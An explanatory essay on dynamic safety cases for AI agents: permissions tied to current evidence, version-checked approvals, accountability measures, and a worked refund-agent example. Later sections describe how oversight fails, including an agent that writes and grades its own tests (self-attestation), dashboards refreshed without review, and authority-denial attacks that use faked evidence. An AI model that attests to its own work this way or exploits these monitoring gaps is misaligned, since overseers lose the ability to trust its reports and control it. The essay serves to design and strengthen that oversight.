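belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

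Their example is software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand, because the formula doesn't account for the quality of the test images. The retailer would have to do the same, since its 3,000 clean tests would otherwise leave an uncertainty of only 0.0007.

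If the retailer simply added live results to these counts, one improper refund would lower its belief only from 99.93% to 99.90%, so a long clean record would make new problems hard to see. Herd and colleagues therefore use a rule in which periods without violations raise confidence gradually, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. The rule is sensibly cautious, but its result is no longer an ordinary probability, and they demonstrate it only in a driving simulation. Like other confidence scores, it would need testing before anyone used it to set a limit.

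Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Ratiu and colleagues list three kinds of response: revising the safety case and its indicators, restricting how the system operates, and changing the system itself. For vehicles, restrictions range from reducing speed to grounding the whole fleet.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari's proposal makes the restriction automatic. It works in six steps:

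1. The principal sets a ceiling, the most authority the agent could ever have.
2. Software selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable to the agent's current state and surroundings.
3. This evidence supports some of the claims about the agent and not others.
4. A policy that people have written turns the supported claims into *effective authority*, the part of the ceiling that the agent may use now.
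5. A version number goes up by one whenever the effective authority changes.
6. Each approved action carries the version number under which the system approved it. A checkpoint in front of the broker or payment service refuses the action if that number is out of date.

In symbols,

A_eff = F(A_max, X, E, C, P), with A_eff never exceeding A_max

where A_max is the ceiling, X the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E the applicable evidence, C the supported claims and P the policy. Effective authority covers more than a sum of money. It includes which actions the agent may take, how independently it may act, and when it needs a person's approval. New evidence can restore or increase it, but only the principal can raise the ceiling.

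In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading agent's order under version 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order reaches the broker, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. Without a checkpoint, the program that empties the queue would send the order because it was already approved. The checkpoint refuses it because version 41 is no longer current. If the firm allows another attempt, the order must go through the whole approval process again under version 42. The policy has not been edited, but it now justifies less authority because the evidence has changed.

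Sometimes one approval lapses while the agent's authority stays the same. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has the required compliance clearance. If the compliance team withdraws that clearance while the order is in the queue, the limit is still $10,000 and the version number does not change. Shajari suggests a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not include one.

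The system records the dependencies between permissions, claims and evidence, so it recalculates only the parts affected by a change. For example, authority to trade live depends on a claim about the model, which in turn depends on an evaluation of that model. This chain has to be recalculated when the model is replaced, but not when the dashboard gets a new colour scheme.

When an agent learns, the firm can suspend the affected permissions until new tests are complete, or keep only those that the existing evidence still supports. It can keep them all if the original evidence explicitly covered that kind of learning.

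### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading project with a simulated broker. The prototype passed all 93 of its tests. Of these, 25 covered the core mechanism alone and 48 covered it with trading rules. The other 20 used invented security operations, and Shajari excludes them from the paper's claims.

One scenario kept the agent the same and changed only the market. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the policy allowed less.

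| Market | Does the evidence apply? | Effective authority | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Live orders of up to $10,000 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | No | Proposals for simulated orders of up to $1,000, which a person must approve | 2 |
| Normal again | Yes | Restored | 3 |

In another test, the system approved an action under version 1, and the agent's authority then shrank. The checkpoint refused the action under version 2, and nothing reached the simulated broker. The example of versions 41 and 42 uses the same mechanism, but this test presented the old approval directly, without a queue. Changing the dashboard theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

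Shajari measured how long it took to recalculate authority with the security rules, but not with the trading rules. The average was under four millionths of a second, excluding the time needed to run the model, gather evidence or contact other systems.

The tests show that the logic works as designed in one simulated domain, but not that it prevents losses. The same person designed the method, the software and the tests, and has patents pending on related ideas. The system was also notified of each change during the tests, so the results do not measure how often it would miss one. Shajari has not compared the method with simpler ones, such as permissions that expire after a few minutes. With a real broker, the version could also change just after the check, when it may be too late to recall the order.

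One test applied two policies to the same evidence after the same market change. The cautious policy cut the agent's orders to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The limit therefore depends on the policy as well as the evidence, so the choice of policy needs its own decision record.

### Accountable partial understanding

Software can track evidence, but people still have to answer for the decision. Dykstra starts from the fact that no person or organisation fully understands a complex system. He calls partial understanding *accountable* if it meets six conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to the refund agent in May.

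| Condition | The refund agent in May |
|---|---|
| The scope and assumptions are explicit. | Partly. The argument names the website and the January version, but not the memory. |
| People can inspect the evidence independently of the agent. | Partly. Two claims have never had any evidence. |
| Someone is responsible for each claim and decision. | Mostly. The head of customer operations owns the grant, but nobody owns the individual claims. |
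| The remaining unknowns are visible. | Partly. They are in the argument but not beside the signature. |
| The people concerned can act on what they know. | Partly. Staff can stop the agent, but a customer can dispute only their own refund. |
| Someone keeps the understanding up to date. | No. |

Dykstra distinguishes this from accepting a risk. An executive can sign a risk register without knowing which uncertainty they are accepting or what would change their mind. He also wants an agent's authority to narrow as the evidence for it weakens, much as Shajari proposes, but he insists that people set the rules for this narrowing in advance.

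He proposes two measures of whether accountability is real. One, *evidence linkage*, is whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence that people can inspect, explicit assumptions and a responsible person. In January, four of the six lowest-level claims in the retailer's argument had evidence. After the May changes, only the claim about the £200 cap clearly still did.

The other measure is *invalidation latency*, the time between evidence going out of date and the organisation noticing. Dykstra suggests measuring it by making deliberate changes. An auditor might alter a prompt, change a tool's permissions or cut off some monitoring data, then see whether the system identifies the affected claims and reduces the agent's authority. The nightly comparison does not cover the refund agent's new memory, so the latency there has no upper limit.

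Dykstra has not tried either measure on a real organisation and acknowledges that such properties are hard to measure. Invalidation latency still seems the more useful of the two, because a firm can test it in an afternoon and cannot improve the result by writing more documents.

### An automatic reduction for the refund agent

The retailer could combine these ideas in a simpler system than Shajari's. The head of customer operations sets a ceiling of £200, and the software in front of the payment service applies the following table.

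| Current evidence | Largest refund without approval |
|---|---|
| Every claim in the argument has current evidence | £200 |
| The cap and the access rights are confirmed, and the agent has passed a short test | £50 |
| Anything less | None |

To pass the short test, the agent must complete 1,000 past cases without an improper refund and fall for no more than one lie in five. Passing the first part suggests that ordinary requests will lead to at most about 30 improper refunds a month. If one live request in 100 is dishonest, successful lies will add about 20 more. At £50 each, those 50 refunds would cost £2,500, the most the retailer will tolerate.

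The same calculation sets a much stricter standard at £200. The tolerance allows about 12 improper refunds a month, and even with the full set of 3,000 clean tests, ordinary requests could still produce up to ten. That means only two lies a month, or one in 50, could succeed without exceeding the tolerance. The agent may never meet that standard, in which case £200 was too high from the start.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model one night without telling anyone. By morning, the agent has decided six of the 50 fixed requests differently. The software cuts the limit to zero and moves the grant from version 7 to version 8. A £180 refund that the agent approved the evening before, but has not yet paid, goes to staff. The short set of tests takes about two days, and staff handle roughly 670 requests in the meantime. If the evidence supports it, the limit then rises to £50, and to £200 four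 days later, when the full six-day set is finished.

Expiry dates cover changes that the software misses. The whole grant lapses after three months, and each piece of evidence has its own expiry date. If staff skip the weekly sample twice, for example, the claim about improper refunds no longer has current evidence and the limit falls to £50. Missing data therefore restricts what the agent can do. Shajari applies the same principle to the checkpoint, which refuses an action if it cannot confirm the current version in time.

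*ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety cases for robots and similar systems, requires that the automatic evaluation only report whether the case is still valid and never take control. This is sensible for a robot, which can cause harm by stopping suddenly. The refund agent can fall back on staff approval fairly safely, and a mistaken reduction in its limit would mostly waste time, so the retailer can let software lower the limit. Raising it should require the owner's agreement, because a mistaken increase costs money.

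### Assumptions nobody wrote down

All of this monitoring depends on someone having identified the right assumptions. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while every indicator attached to it looks fine. Shajari's version numbers have the same weakness, since they change only after news of a relevant change reaches the system. If nobody listed the reliability of the courier's tracking data as an assumption, the agent keeps its full authority even when that data becomes unreliable.

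The best reply is to measure outcomes as well as assumptions. Staff who reinvestigate a random sample of requests can find improper refunds whatever the cause. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One detects a loss that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator, which shows that the firm's list is missing an assumption. They have not yet tested these indicators in practice.

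This reply is convincing for refunds, where mistakes are frequent, small and mostly recoverable. It is much weaker for an agent that controls access to a hospital's records or a power station, because the first bad outcome could be the disaster the safety case was meant to prevent. Such agents need tighter limits from the start because monitoring may give no useful warning.

### Paper safety at higher speed

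Automatic updating could also make paper safety worse. A dashboard can show every claim in green because a program refreshed the dates overnight, even if nobody has looked at the agent for months. The risk is greatest when the agent helps produce the evidence. Dykstra describes "a polished form of self-attestation" in which a programming agent writes a change and its tests, summarises the results and declares them sufficient.

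He proposes keeping the evidence separate from the agent. People can check an agent's work with tests that it did not write and cannot alter, and a different team or tool can try to disprove the agent's claims. A second AI model is a weak check if it has the same prompts, tools and data as the first. The more serious the possible harm, the greater the separation should be.

A firm can also test the dashboard by breaking something on purpose. For example, the retailer could add an untested tool to a copy of the agent. If every claim stays green, the dashboard is missing changes that matter. The first safety cases to test this way are those that have never led to a reduction in an agent's authority during a year of frequent changes. This is a good reply, but it depends on firms choosing to run tests that may embarrass them.

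### Agents that keep losing their permissions

An agent that loses its authority after every change may be too unreliable to use. If the refund agent changes every ten days, it will spend two days with no authority, four with a £50 limit and at most four with a £200 limit. In Shajari's prototype, a change to any part of an agent's authority also cancels every pending approval, including those the change does not affect. Outsiders could make the system keep restricting the agent by creating apparent evidence of a problem, which Shajari calls an *authority-denial attack*.

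Much of this disruption is avoidable. The retailer can test planned changes before they go live, recheck only the claims that a change affects, and reduce the limit in steps instead of stopping the agent. Shajari suggests asking for a second source before acting on an ambiguous signal, but reacting at once to clear proof of tampering. A waiting period before authority is restored would stop it from being repeatedly withdrawn and returned. Nobody has yet measured how well these methods work against a determined attacker.

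If an agent still spends most of its time restricted, it is changing faster than anyone can test it. Without the rule, it would have kept its permissions on those days based on outdated evidence. The owner can slow the changes, pay for faster tests or accept a lower permanent limit on the agent's permissions.

Each time the refund agent loses its authority, the fallback sends more than 300 requests a day to staff, who may soon approve them with little care. The retailer should therefore plant some false requests among them and count how many staff approve.
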